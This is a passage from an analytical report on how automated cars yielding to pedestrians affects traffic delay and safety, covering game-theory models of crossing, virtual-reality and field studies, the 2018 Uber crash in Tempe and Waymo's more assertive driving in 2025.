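For comparison, the US *Highway Capacity Manual* uses a standard rate of 1,900 vehicles an hour for today's traffic. *Platoons of connected vehicles can double throughput in urban roads* (2015) arrived at 3,960 by assuming that connected cars could cross an intersection at 30 mph with 40 feet (12 metres) from one front bumper to the next. A researcher who assumes a short following time is therefore almost certain to find that automated cars reduce delay. Assuming a long one has the opposite effect. If cautious cars left gaps long enough to lower the rate to 1,600 an hour, the same false stop would cause about 400 vehicle-seconds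 of delay.

The cautious profile also slows traffic by keeping enough distance to stop even if the car in front halts instantly, and by accelerating more slowly from a standstill. Traffic volume matters too, because small differences in following distance have much more effect close to capacity. The Ankara intersection handled 5,386 vehicles in its busiest hour, and the Dayton one handled about 1,300.

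Simulations would be more convincing with settings based on real automated cars, but even those give mixed results. Li and colleagues cite two. The one by Şentürk Berktaş and Tanyel found significantly lower capacity at intersections, while the one by Huang and colleagues found that a road network could carry more traffic.

None of this depends on whether the cars stop for pedestrians who aren't going to cross. A car can make many false stops or none, whatever gap it leaves to the car ahead. In a simulation with short following times, the gains at traffic lights could easily hide the delay from false stops. Both the optimistic and the pessimistic results are therefore weak evidence about whether false stops matter.

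Few traffic models include pedestrians who interact with automated cars. Chen and colleagues simulated a crossing without signals and found that a car programmed to yield gently got through faster than their model of a human driver. This suggests that yielding need not be slow. But all their simulated pedestrians intended to cross, so the simulation didn't include stops for people who had no intention of crossing.

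*PedSUMO* (Colley, Czymmeck and colleagues, 2024) works on a much larger scale. It extends the traffic simulator SUMO so that pedestrians in whole cities, including Ingolstadt and Monaco, sometimes step out in front of an automated car that has priority. The chance depends on factors such as how long the person has waited and how wide the street is. The resulting stops are necessary, and the published analysis covers crossing probabilities and collisions, not delay. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that some of their numbers may be educated guesses, because earlier studies often reported that a factor mattered but not how much.

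Newer benchmarks measure how a car's driving affects the traffic around it. *Ego2Flow* (2026) includes a test that tracks how a disturbance spreads and adds up the speed lost by all vehicles, and its measurements also cover vehicles still waiting to enter the road network. *VehicleArena* (2026) has general-purpose AI models drive simulated cars and compares the surrounding traffic with a run of the same task in SUMO. GPT-5.6-Sol put the largest overall burden on other vehicles, and on the basic tasks this was mainly because its slow driving delayed them or kept them from finishing their trips. These scores combine all causes of delay, but a researcher could use the same approach to isolate false stops by simulating the same street twice, once with a car that stops only for people who cross and once with a car that also stops for some who don't.

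### Pedestrians' time

Pedestrians also lose time when drivers don't yield. *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025) reports that at intersections without signals, human drivers yielded 44% of the time on roads with a 30 mph limit and 25% of the time on 35 mph roads. Suppose cars arrive every six seconds, a pedestrian can cross only when one yields, and each driver decides independently. On average, 1.3 cars would pass before one yielded on the 30 mph road and three on the 35 mph road, so the pedestrian would wait about 8 seconds on the first and 18 on the second. A car that reliably yielded would save most of that wait.

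Drivers don't actually decide independently whether to yield. In the same data, 75% of drivers yielded when an oncoming vehicle did, compared with 3% when it did not. This may be partly because drivers in both directions are more likely to stop for some pedestrians and at some crossings. But if drivers also copy each other, one automated car that yields could lead oncoming drivers to stop too, letting the pedestrian cross the whole road.

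If each car carries 1.5 people, an 11-second stop delays people in cars by a total of about 23 person-seconds on the quiet street and 227 on the busy road. On the quiet street, a useful stop takes somewhat more time from people in cars than it saves one pedestrian, and about as much as it saves two or three people crossing together. On the busy road, cars arrive every 2.4 seconds and the pedestrian's wait is shorter at the same yielding rates, so at least 30 people would have to cross together to save as much time as the drivers and passengers lose.

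False stops add delay, usually without saving anyone time. If the car makes two false stops for every useful one, the delay on the quiet street rises to 68 person-seconds per useful stop. Saved time alone therefore can't justify a very cautious policy. The main reasons for one have to be preventing injuries and respecting the priority that pedestrians often have at a crosswalk.

The number of people per vehicle also varies widely around the average of 1.5. If one of the 27 vehicles delayed on the busy road is a bus carrying 40 people, about half of the people delayed are on that bus. A city that cares about total travel time should worry more about false stops on bus routes than on other streets with the same number of vehicles.

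Making pedestrians wait can also put them at risk. Earlier studies of real people found that the longer they wait, the more willing they are to cross in a gap of the same size, and *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reproduces this pattern. A car that doesn't stop for a pedestrian, to save its passengers a few seconds, may therefore make that pedestrian more likely to step out in front of the next car.

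Automated cars don't always save pedestrians time, however. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) looked at encounters in which someone had to act to avoid a crash. The pedestrian gave way in 46% of those involving automated vehicles and 37% of those involving human drivers. In the Argo AI recordings, pedestrians who let a vehicle go first crossed 3.9 seconds after an automated car and 3.4 seconds after a human driver. Li and colleagues suggest caution or curiosity as possible reasons. A car that slows down without making its purpose clear can delay the pedestrian as well as the traffic.

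*Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023) tested a yellow signal meaning that the car had detected the pedestrians and would stop if they stepped out. Compared with no signal, it significantly reduced their waiting time and total crossing time. When the researchers added groups of cars with a blue signal, meaning that they would not stop, pedestrians waited longer at the kerb and in the middle of the road. The yellow signal could also shorten some false stops, because a person who knows that the car will wait can cross at once or wave it on. But pedestrians who are sure that a car will yield may cross in front of it more often, which would cause more stops.

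## Do pedestrians take advantage of vehicles that always yield?

Some pedestrians do. During trials in France and Greece, people regularly cut in front of an automated minibus once they had learned that it stopped for everything. But adults in experiments often hesitate more around automated cars than around human drivers, and robotaxis don't yield reliably enough to show how pedestrians would treat a car that always yields. A car that sometimes didn't yield might discourage people from stepping out, but its designers would be deciding in advance that it would hit someone.

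### Crossing as a game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, both lose much more. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies the game to a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk. The payoffs below are invented for illustration and given in seconds, with the pedestrian's first. Whoever gives way loses ten seconds, and a collision is as bad as losing a million.

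| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, −10 | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | −10, −10 | −10, 0 |

If the car is certain to yield, the pedestrian should cross, because that avoids a ten-second wait at no risk. A human driver, though, may be drunk or distracted. If the driver fails to stop with probability q, and being hit counts as a loss of 1,000,000 seconds, crossing loses the pedestrian 1,000,000 × q seconds on average. Waiting is then better whenever q is above 1 in 100,000. According to Millard-Ball, this small risk is why pedestrians today almost always let cars go first, even where pedestrians have priority.

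According to Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, an automated car reverses the result only if it has enough room to brake and the pedestrian knows that it is sober, attentive and law-abiding. With the payoffs above, a pedestrian who suspects even a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure should still wait.

The pedestrian also has to recognise the car as automated. This is easy in the city Millard-Ball imagines for 2050, where nearly every car drives itself, but much harder when human drivers share the road. Millard-Ball told UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* that he wanted to step in front of an automated car but always noticed it slightly too late.

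He concludes that automated cars will be slow in dense cities, which may put people off using them. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he compares riding in one to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". He also concludes that streets could become much better for walking, because people could cross wherever they liked. Cities could discourage this by putting up fences, removing crosswalks and fining jaywalkers, or encourage it by creating more pedestrian streets and moving drop-off points to the edge of shopping districts.

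How much cars slow down depends on how many people cross. Suppose each person who steps out blocks a lane for six seconds. If 60 people an hour cross one at a time, they block the lane for a tenth of the hour. Blocking it completely would take 600 people an hour, and on a street that busy many would cross together, which blocks the lane for less time. Complete gridlock is therefore a problem for a few very crowded places.

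Some of this behavior may not count as taking advantage. Someone who makes a car stop at a marked crosswalk is often just using a priority that the law already gives them. It is fairer to say that pedestrians take advantage when they cross mid-block without priority or repeatedly step out to annoy the passengers.

### Sequential Chicken

Millard-Ball's game has a single decision, but in a street encounter the two sides watch each other for several seconds. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, proposed a model called Sequential Chicken that allows for this. It resembles a board game:

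1. The pedestrian and the car approach the same point at right angles, along paths made of squares.
2. On each turn, both choose a speed at the same moment. Slow is one square and fast is two. Neither can swerve, stop completely or signal.
3. If both are on the last two squares of their paths (numbered 1 and 0) at the same time, they collide, and each pays the collision cost. Otherwise each loses only the time spent.
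4. The solution works backwards from the end. Each position is a small two-by-two game, and its four outcomes are the values of the positions that the players could reach next.

If the car has y squares left and the pedestrian has x, the value v(y, x) is the expected result, with best play, of this game:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
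| Car fast | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

Suppose the vehicle and the pedestrian each have three squares left, a slow turn loses one second, and a collision counts as losing 100 seconds. If both go fast, they collide on square 1. If both go slow, they reach square 2, and every pair of moves from there ends in a collision. They avoid a collision only if one goes fast and the other goes slow.

The best strategy here is for each player to choose at random, slowing with probability 99/199, just under a half. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) explain in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* that if a player's move were certain, the other could predict and exploit it. About half of the games that get this far end in a collision, so the position is worth roughly −50 seconds to each player. Both therefore have a strong reason to settle who yields before they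 reach it.

The tie breaks as soon as only one player slows, and the other then goes first. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) describe how the probability of yielding rises gradually towards a half as the two get closer. There is always some chance that neither has yielded, so a collision is always possible. In the model, pedestrians sometimes let the car go first because of this risk.

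Measuring the collision cost in seconds avoids putting a price on injuries. A value of 100 means that a player would accept a guaranteed delay of 100 seconds to avoid one collision. Researchers can't derive this number from the model, so they have to infer it from how people behave.

In an early experiment, Camara and colleagues had eight pairs of people play the board game with cards. Oddly, the players cared more about saving time than about avoiding collisions. They also collided more often when the winner got two chocolates and the loser one, even though neither got any if they collided.

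### The experiment with a real vehicle

Soni and Fox have since tried the model on OpenPodcar2, a small research vehicle that carries one person. Its firmware limited it to 0.2 m/s, so it took more than 20 seconds to cover the 4.3 metres to the point where the paths met. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed in front of it 20 times, starting 6 to 8 metres away. They had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to about 0.4 m/s.

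Twice a second, the software checked whether the vehicle and the pedestrian were on course to meet. If they were, it chose full or half speed at random from the model's solution, using a collision penalty of 100 seconds. Because the software did not treat pedestrians as obstacles, a passenger held a handle that cut the power when released. The volunteers knew that the passenger would abort the crossing if they were in danger, and that an aborted crossing would count as failed.

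The recordings contain 5,773 data points, of which 572 were conflict states, in which the pedestrian and the vehicle would have met if both had kept going. The pedestrian ended up going first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. In 26% of them, the pedestrian slowed immediately. The chance that a person had already yielded rose from about zero at 4 metres to nearly one at the meeting point, in the S-shaped curve that the model predicts. The model fit best when it treated a collision as only as bad as a 3-second delay. It was less accurate in the last metre, where it predicts that people yield about half the time but almost all of them did.

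The experimenter started the vehicle closer after each crossing the pedestrian won and further away after each one the pedestrian lost. This produces many close contests but also pushes the results towards an even split, so the 57% figure doesn't measure how often pedestrians beat automated cars.

The experiment doesn't directly test Millard-Ball's prediction either, because the vehicle never had a policy of always yielding. The closest evidence is incidental and comes from the safety rules. The passenger made three emergency stops, and each time the volunteer admitted to deliberately testing the passenger's reactions. These volunteers said they would have been less aggressive without that protection. Three stops in 540 crossings is not many, but the volunteers behaved as Millard-Ball predicted, taking advantage of a passenger they knew would stop the vehicle.

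### What 0.2 metres per second can show

Treating a collision as no worse than a 3-second delay makes no sense in ordinary traffic, where almost anyone would wait much longer to avoid being hit by a car. The volunteers in the experiment had little reason to fear a nudge at 0.2 m/s, especially with someone ready to cut the power. At 30 mph, the same vehicle would have about 4,500 times as much kinetic energy.

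The pedestrians may have disliked having a vehicle so close. The model applies the collision cost whenever both players are on the last squares, whether or not they touch, so it can't separate fear of injury from discomfort. It also assumes that both sides have the same collision cost, but the vehicle's was 100 seconds and the pedestrians' was apparently 3.

Earlier results suggest that the laboratory had a lot to do with it. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, report that pairs of people who walked towards each other in a laboratory, with no vehicle at all, also had a collision cost of about 3 seconds. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit them, the estimate was close to infinite. People seem to have taken a virtual car that could run them over more seriously than a real vehicle that could not. (Soni and Fox describe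 the virtual-reality estimates as unrealistically low too, so the two accounts don't quite agree.)

The slow experiment shows that the controller can run on a physical vehicle, but it can't be used to estimate how many people would step out in front of a robotaxi at 30 mph. It is better evidence about delivery robots on pavements, though most of those are also faster than the test vehicle.

### Two virtual-reality studies that seem to disagree

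Virtual reality lets researchers use ordinary traffic speeds without endangering participants. *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings*, a study led from Clemson University, found that a signal on the car made people cross sooner. In *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality*, Kalatian and Farooq (2020) found that people in the Toronto area waited longer when the traffic included automated cars.

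| | Clemson | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 113 adults |
| What the researchers varied | Signals on automated cars | Whether some, all or none of the cars were automated |
| How the cars behaved | Some negotiated, some never yielded | All braked for anyone who stepped out |
| Time spent at the kerb | 1.8 s shorter with a yellow signal, but 2.1 s longer than that when non-yielding cars with a blue signal joined in | Longer with automated cars, and longest in mixed traffic |

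The yellow signal meant that the car would negotiate with the pedestrian, but it did not guarantee a stop. The car slowed only when the person reached the strip of road directly ahead of it, and it drove on if they waited at the kerb. Cars without the signal behaved identically, so the 1.8 seconds came from what people knew about the car. The researchers had taught everyone what the signals meant and checked that they understood.

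In Toronto, participants could see that a car had no driver but had no indication of what it would do next. The two results are compatible because people cross sooner when they have good reason to think a car will respond to them, and hang back when they don't know. This fits Millard-Ball's condition about trust and suggests that the caution could fade as people get used to the cars.

The Toronto result is also less solid than it sounds. The effect of automation was not significant in a standard statistical model and appeared only in a more flexible model based on a neural network. Even that model put pairs of waiting times in the right order only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kalatian and Farooq also left out crossings with a margin of less than 1.5 seconds, where reckless behaviour would show up, because they wanted to study safe crossings.

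They left out the children and teenagers as well, for behaving too unpredictably. Some of the teenagers had worked out that the virtual cars would always brake. They stepped in front of a car to stop it, moved back until it set off and then stepped out again, several times over. Kalatian and Farooq expect the same to happen on real streets, particularly at low speeds. It is the clearest case of exploitation in either study, and it is missing from the statistics. (A headset also makes the game free, since nobody in virtual reality can get hurt.)

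Other studies show a similar gap between what people expect and what they do. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian survey in which 493 people reported a greater intention to make risky crossings in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers. It also describes a French virtual-reality experiment in which 60 people hesitated in front of automated cars and took longer to cross. But they accepted shorter gaps when an automated car gave way in the near lane and a conventional car was approaching in the far one. A pedestrian who trusts the first car too much could be hit by the second, as in the multiple threat passes around the shuttle in Rochester.

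Most virtual-reality experiments can't show whether pedestrians take advantage of cars that always yield, because the cars in them sometimes drive on. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) found that in 22 studies, or 71% of those it covered, the car could either yield or drive on, which gave participants a reason to watch it carefully. In *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, an experiment with 30 people, trust depended partly on whether the car drove defensively or aggressively. Pedestrians might trust a car far more after it had yielded every day for a year than after half an hour in a headset, so their behaviour could change with experience.

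### Evidence from real streets

The best-known field evidence comes from an automated minibus that ran for several weeks on commuter routes in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. According to Camara and colleagues, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of it once they had learned that it stopped for any obstacle, and some pedestrians did so for fun. They took this from a study that was still in preparation, and they don't give a count or a comparison with ordinary buses. Their account shows that people exploited the minibus, but not how much time it lost as a result.

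Robotaxis don't always yield, as Planetizen's account of Fowler's crossings shows, so they are a poor test of the theory that pedestrians take advantage of vehicles that do. A pedestrian who has had a robotaxi fail to yield has good reason to wait.

People sometimes block robotaxis on purpose. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) describes a crowd in San Francisco's Marina District that cheered as men climbed on a Waymo shortly before 2 am. At one point, three Waymos had stalled. This is closer to vandalism than to crossing the road, and a car that yielded slightly less readily to pedestrians would not have prevented it.

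Recordings of ordinary traffic mostly show pedestrians hesitating. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) identified 23 cases in which a pedestrian hesitated in front of a turning vehicle. Nine involved automated cars, a surprisingly high number given how few automated cars were in the data. Human drivers often slowed earlier, which may have signaled to pedestrians that they could cross. The automated cars kept a steadier speed, and some pedestrians slowed down even though the car had done nothing sudden.

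*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* found that pedestrians gave way more often to automated vehicles than to human drivers overall, but not when the vehicle was fast and the pedestrian slow. In those encounters, pedestrians gave way to automated vehicles 74% of the time and to human drivers 78% of the time. The overall difference may therefore partly reflect the mix of speeds, which makes it weaker evidence that pedestrians are more cautious around automated vehicles. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) cites research in which people expected driverless cars always to stop for them, but observation of real encounters found no discernible difference in how people behaved.

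A good test would follow the same streets over time, because people learn to exploit yielding vehicles through repeated encounters. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) used an inexpensive method in *Ghost Driver*, but recorded only one-off encounters. They hid a driver inside a car seat costume and observed how 67 people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle dealt with a car that seemed to have nobody at the wheel. A robotaxi company could use its own logs to check whether pedestrians in each neighbourhood step out at shorter distances a year after launch than in the first month.

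### A small chance of not yielding

Fox and colleagues' model implies that the car should occasionally not yield, so that pedestrians have less reason to take advantage of it. With the payoffs in the first table, a 1 in 100,000 chance of not yielding is enough to make crossing no better for the pedestrian than waiting. But some people will step out whatever the policy, because they are children, can't see the car or have misjudged its speed. If this happened 100,000 times a day across a country, cars would, by design, drive at about one person a day.

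The threat would also be hard to communicate. Few people can tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from no risk, so pedestrians would have to learn about the policy from the company's advertising or from collisions. Ordinary errors also mean that no car stops every time. If those errors already cause a car to hit one in 100,000 of the people who step out in front of it, pedestrians have the same reason to wait without a programmed threat.

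Timing also weakens a car's threat to keep going. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models a game in which the pedestrian moves first and the car then brakes or keeps going. Once someone is in the road, any car that gives enough weight to avoiding collisions does better by braking, and a pedestrian who knows this can ignore the threat. The formula for deciding when to yield gives the same answer, because the pedestrian is now almost certain to cross. Designers can make the threat believable only by programming the car in advance to keep going, even when braking would be better at that moment.

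This also makes it very hard to defend in law. Camara and Fox acknowledge that a court might treat such a programming decision as premeditation, which generally distinguishes murder from manslaughter. They know of almost no precedent for engineers building a system to deliberately harm members of the public, even to benefit a larger number of people. They call provoking occasional crashes "undesirable and unethical".

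A car's threat not to yield works only because the car is prepared to hit people. A speed limit above walking pace also trades lives for time, but those deaths are a side effect of faster travel, and the limit would work just as well if nobody died. At a marked crosswalk, carrying out the threat would also punish people for doing something the law allows.

The model also raises a concern about fairness, because the player with less to lose from a collision gets to go first more often. Camara and Fox point out that this can make it rational to buy a heavy SUV, and suggest that taxes could counter the effect. A fleet that used the same advantage against pedestrians would save time by making the people with the most to lose wait.

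### Would discomfort be enough?

Camara and Fox's preferred alternative is for the car to make assertive pedestrians uncomfortable by coming close to them. They draw on the anthropologist Edward Hall's work on personal space, which puts the "personal" zone between 0.45 and 1.2 metres from the body. In the model, a frequent mild penalty can replace a terrible one that almost never occurs. They also mention horns, jets of water and screens that shame the offender.

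Penalties would have to be frequent or severe to deter pedestrians from crossing. If a penalty is as unpleasant as losing D seconds, the car must apply it with a probability of at least 10/D to deter someone who would otherwise wait ten seconds. A penalty as unpleasant as losing 20 seconds would therefore have to follow at least half of such crossings. The fit from Soni and Fox's experiment might suggest that a car coming close is only as unpleasant as losing 3 seconds. If so, coming close every time would deter only people who could save less than 3 seconds by crossing.

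A faster approach would be more unpleasant mainly because it would be more dangerous. At 20 mph, a car covers 1.2 metres in just over a tenth of a second, so a slight delay in braking could cause a collision. At walking pace, a gentle stop takes about a metre, including half a second's delay. The method is therefore plausible only for vehicles that are already crawling, such as a delivery robot or a car stuck in a crowd.

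In a consultation that began in November 2018, two British law reform bodies, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, asked when it might be appropriate for an automated vehicle to "edge through pedestrians". They worried about groups of people blocking its path, but they accepted that this would be controversial and had not reached a conclusion, according to London Reconnections' *Law Commission asks if driverless cars can nudge pedestrians*.

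In *Response to the Law Commissions ‘joint preliminary consultation paper’ on Automated Vehicles*, Norbury set out the position of the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a British road safety body. The council wants automated vehicles to make vulnerable road users feel safe, which includes not passing close to them except in an emergency. Deliberately making pedestrians uncomfortable fails that test. It would also frighten people who had done nothing to provoke it, because a car that can't reliably predict who is about to cross will be no better at identifying who is taking advantage.

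## What happened when developers made vehicles stop less readily?

Uber and Waymo both made their vehicles stop less readily, at different stages of development and in very different ways. Uber's test cars waited a second before any emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and in 2018 one of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators named a distracted operator as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. Waymo made its robotaxis more assertive in 2025. They still injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, but the published figures can't show whether the change made them safer or more dangerous.

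### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a road with working street lights. An operator sat in the driver's seat, ready in theory to take over. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, well away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did. This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

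| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path, outside the car's lane |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
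| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane. The car plans to steer round it. |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path. The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking. |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends. An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel. |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

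The sensors detected the woman early enough, when the car was 107 metres away, but the software failed in classification and prediction. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. After each change, it treated the woman as a new object with no known movement and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would move as such objects usually do, which for a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane meant continuing along that lane, so neither prediction put her in front of the car.

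The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even the correct label might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it had to predict their paths from their measured movement, which it could do only while the label stayed the same. Yet Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on test drives.

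At 4.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 80 metres away. A gentle stop from its speed takes about 77 metres, including half a second's delay. For the first 1.4 seconds after the radar detected her, the car could therefore have stopped without hard braking.

The changing labels were also a sign that the predictions were unreliable. If the car had started slowing at 1 m/s² when its lidar first detected an unknown object, it would have reached the woman about 0.6 seconds later and at about 32 mph, even with no other braking. A car that slowed this gently for every object it couldn't identify would lose a little time to each false alarm.

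### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for a deceleration above 7 m/s², or for the deceleration to build up faster than 5 m/s³ (engineers call this rate "jerk"). The software then followed fixed rules:

1. It suppressed braking for one second, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path or the operator took over. The operator got no alert at this point.
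2. If the car could still avoid a collision within the two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed.
3. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the collision less severe.

Uber told investigators that it introduced the first rule, "action suppression", because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Some of these may have followed unnecessary braking, but the NTSB doesn't give the number.

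Removing the one-second pause, the best-known part of the design, would probably have changed little on its own. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph, too fast to stop within its limits. Without the pause, the third rule would have applied immediately, and the car would have sounded its alert and begun slowing gently one second sooner.

Allowing the car to brake just to soften the impact would have helped more, but the limit on jerk would have reduced the benefit. At 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. By a rough calculation, it would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph, compared with about 18 mph if it had immediately decelerated at 7 m/s².

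The SUV also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no mechanism for resolving conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path with its system on. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 of the simulations, the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. These are best-case results because the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

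### The operator and the probable cause

With action suppression in place, Uber relied on the operator to brake in an emergency. It required operators to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake. This operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of her driving time looking down towards the centre console, including nearly all of the last six seconds. When police recreated the scene, an officer driving the SUV could see a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away.

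NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed several contributing factors:

- Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators ineffectively and did too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.
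- The pedestrian, whose blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, crossed outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transportation department did not oversee automated vehicle testing closely enough.

NTSB did not name action suppression in the probable cause or the contributing factors. But in its separate findings, it criticised the rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable, because the rule made testing on public roads riskier.

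It is arguably reasonable to let a trained person decide whether an apparent emergency is real, particularly when the software is immature and a false alarm means violent braking at 45 mph, but only if that person is watching. Uber made that less likely by cutting the operators in each car from two to one in autumn 2017 and by rarely checking the videos that showed whether they were paying attention. In the checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy.

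### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it. The car now braked hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and the limit on jerk was four times as high. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it allowed for the possibility that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

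According to Uber, false alarms did not increase. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company was by then testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. At that speed, a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so it faces fewer situations that it could mistake for emergencies.

Uber also simulated the Tempe crash with its new software. The simulated car recognised the pedestrian from 88 metres and avoided the crash by starting to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. In the real crash, the action suppression pause began nearly three seconds later than that. If the simulation is right, better prediction mattered far more than removing the pause. Better prediction also reduces the need for a pause, because there are fewer false alarms to suppress.

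### Complaints about Waymo at crosswalks

Waymo's case differs because its driverless cars were already carrying paying passengers, and the company never announced anything like a ban on emergency braking. Complaints that the cars didn't yield to pedestrians also began before the change Waymo has acknowledged.

Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* quotes Fowler's December 2024 Washington Post account, in which he says he tried to cross in front of Waymos more than 20 times and they stopped about three times in ten. He couldn't work out what made the difference. The cars stopped only some of the time when traffic was heavier, when there was a second pedestrian or when he put a foot in the road, but they always stopped when he darted into the street. With so few attempts, the true stopping rate at that crosswalk could plausibly be anywhere from about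 12% to 54%.

Waymo replied that whether its cars stop depends on signs of the person's intent, such as moving forward, and on the speed and proximity of other vehicles. A car might not stop if the cars next to it don't yield. The company did not admit breaking any law but acknowledged an "opportunity for continued improvement" in how its cars interact with pedestrians.

The point about neighbouring cars has some merit. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* notes that the road had a 35 mph limit and that many human drivers drove through the crosswalk too. Stopping when cars in the next lane don't can lead to a multiple threat pass, as it did around the shuttle in Rochester. But Phil Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said that Waymo's cars should stop conspicuously for anyone standing in a marked crosswalk,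 because this might encourage other drivers to stop too.

Three in ten is close to the 25% yielding rate for human drivers on 35 mph roads in the data described earlier, so Waymo's cars may have been behaving much like the drivers around them. Fowler objected that they should do better. He reads California law as requiring cars to always stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, whatever their software predicts.

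### "Confidently assertive"

In June 2025, SFist summarised a San Francisco Chronicle report that Waymos had begun to drive more like people. For example, they started rolling at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, which many human drivers do even though it is technically against the rules. Waymo's David Margines said engineers had been testing behaviours to make trips less frustratingly slow. He argued that an assertive car is more predictable because it does what other drivers expect. He also said the company's data showed the changes had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data.

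In December 2025, Bindley reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, told her that Waymo needed this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because overly passive cars become disruptive. One pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, told her that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front, while he was still in the crosswalk. Other people described illegal U-turns and lane changes without a signal. Ludwick would not discuss specific incidents. In the WRVO radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley reported that Waymo said it had not set out to make its cars bend rules.

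Starting before the pedestrian reaches the kerb does reduce traffic delay. Suppose someone has cleared the car's lane but still has seven metres of road to cross, which takes five seconds at a normal walking pace. A car that waits for them to reach the kerb might stop for 11 seconds instead of six. On the busy road in the earlier example, leaving after six seconds would cut the total delay from 151 vehicle-seconds to about 45.

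Someone who has already passed the car is usually in little danger from it unless they turn back, as in Chao's simulation. A second pedestrian following close behind may still be in danger. Schreiber's account suggests that an early start can also frighten people without endangering them. Starting early is much less risky than driving past someone who is about to step out, and neither news report shows that Waymo's cars began driving past such people more often in 2025. Both reports rely on individual observations, so they can't show how common any of the new behaviour was.

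### Waymo's record with pedestrians

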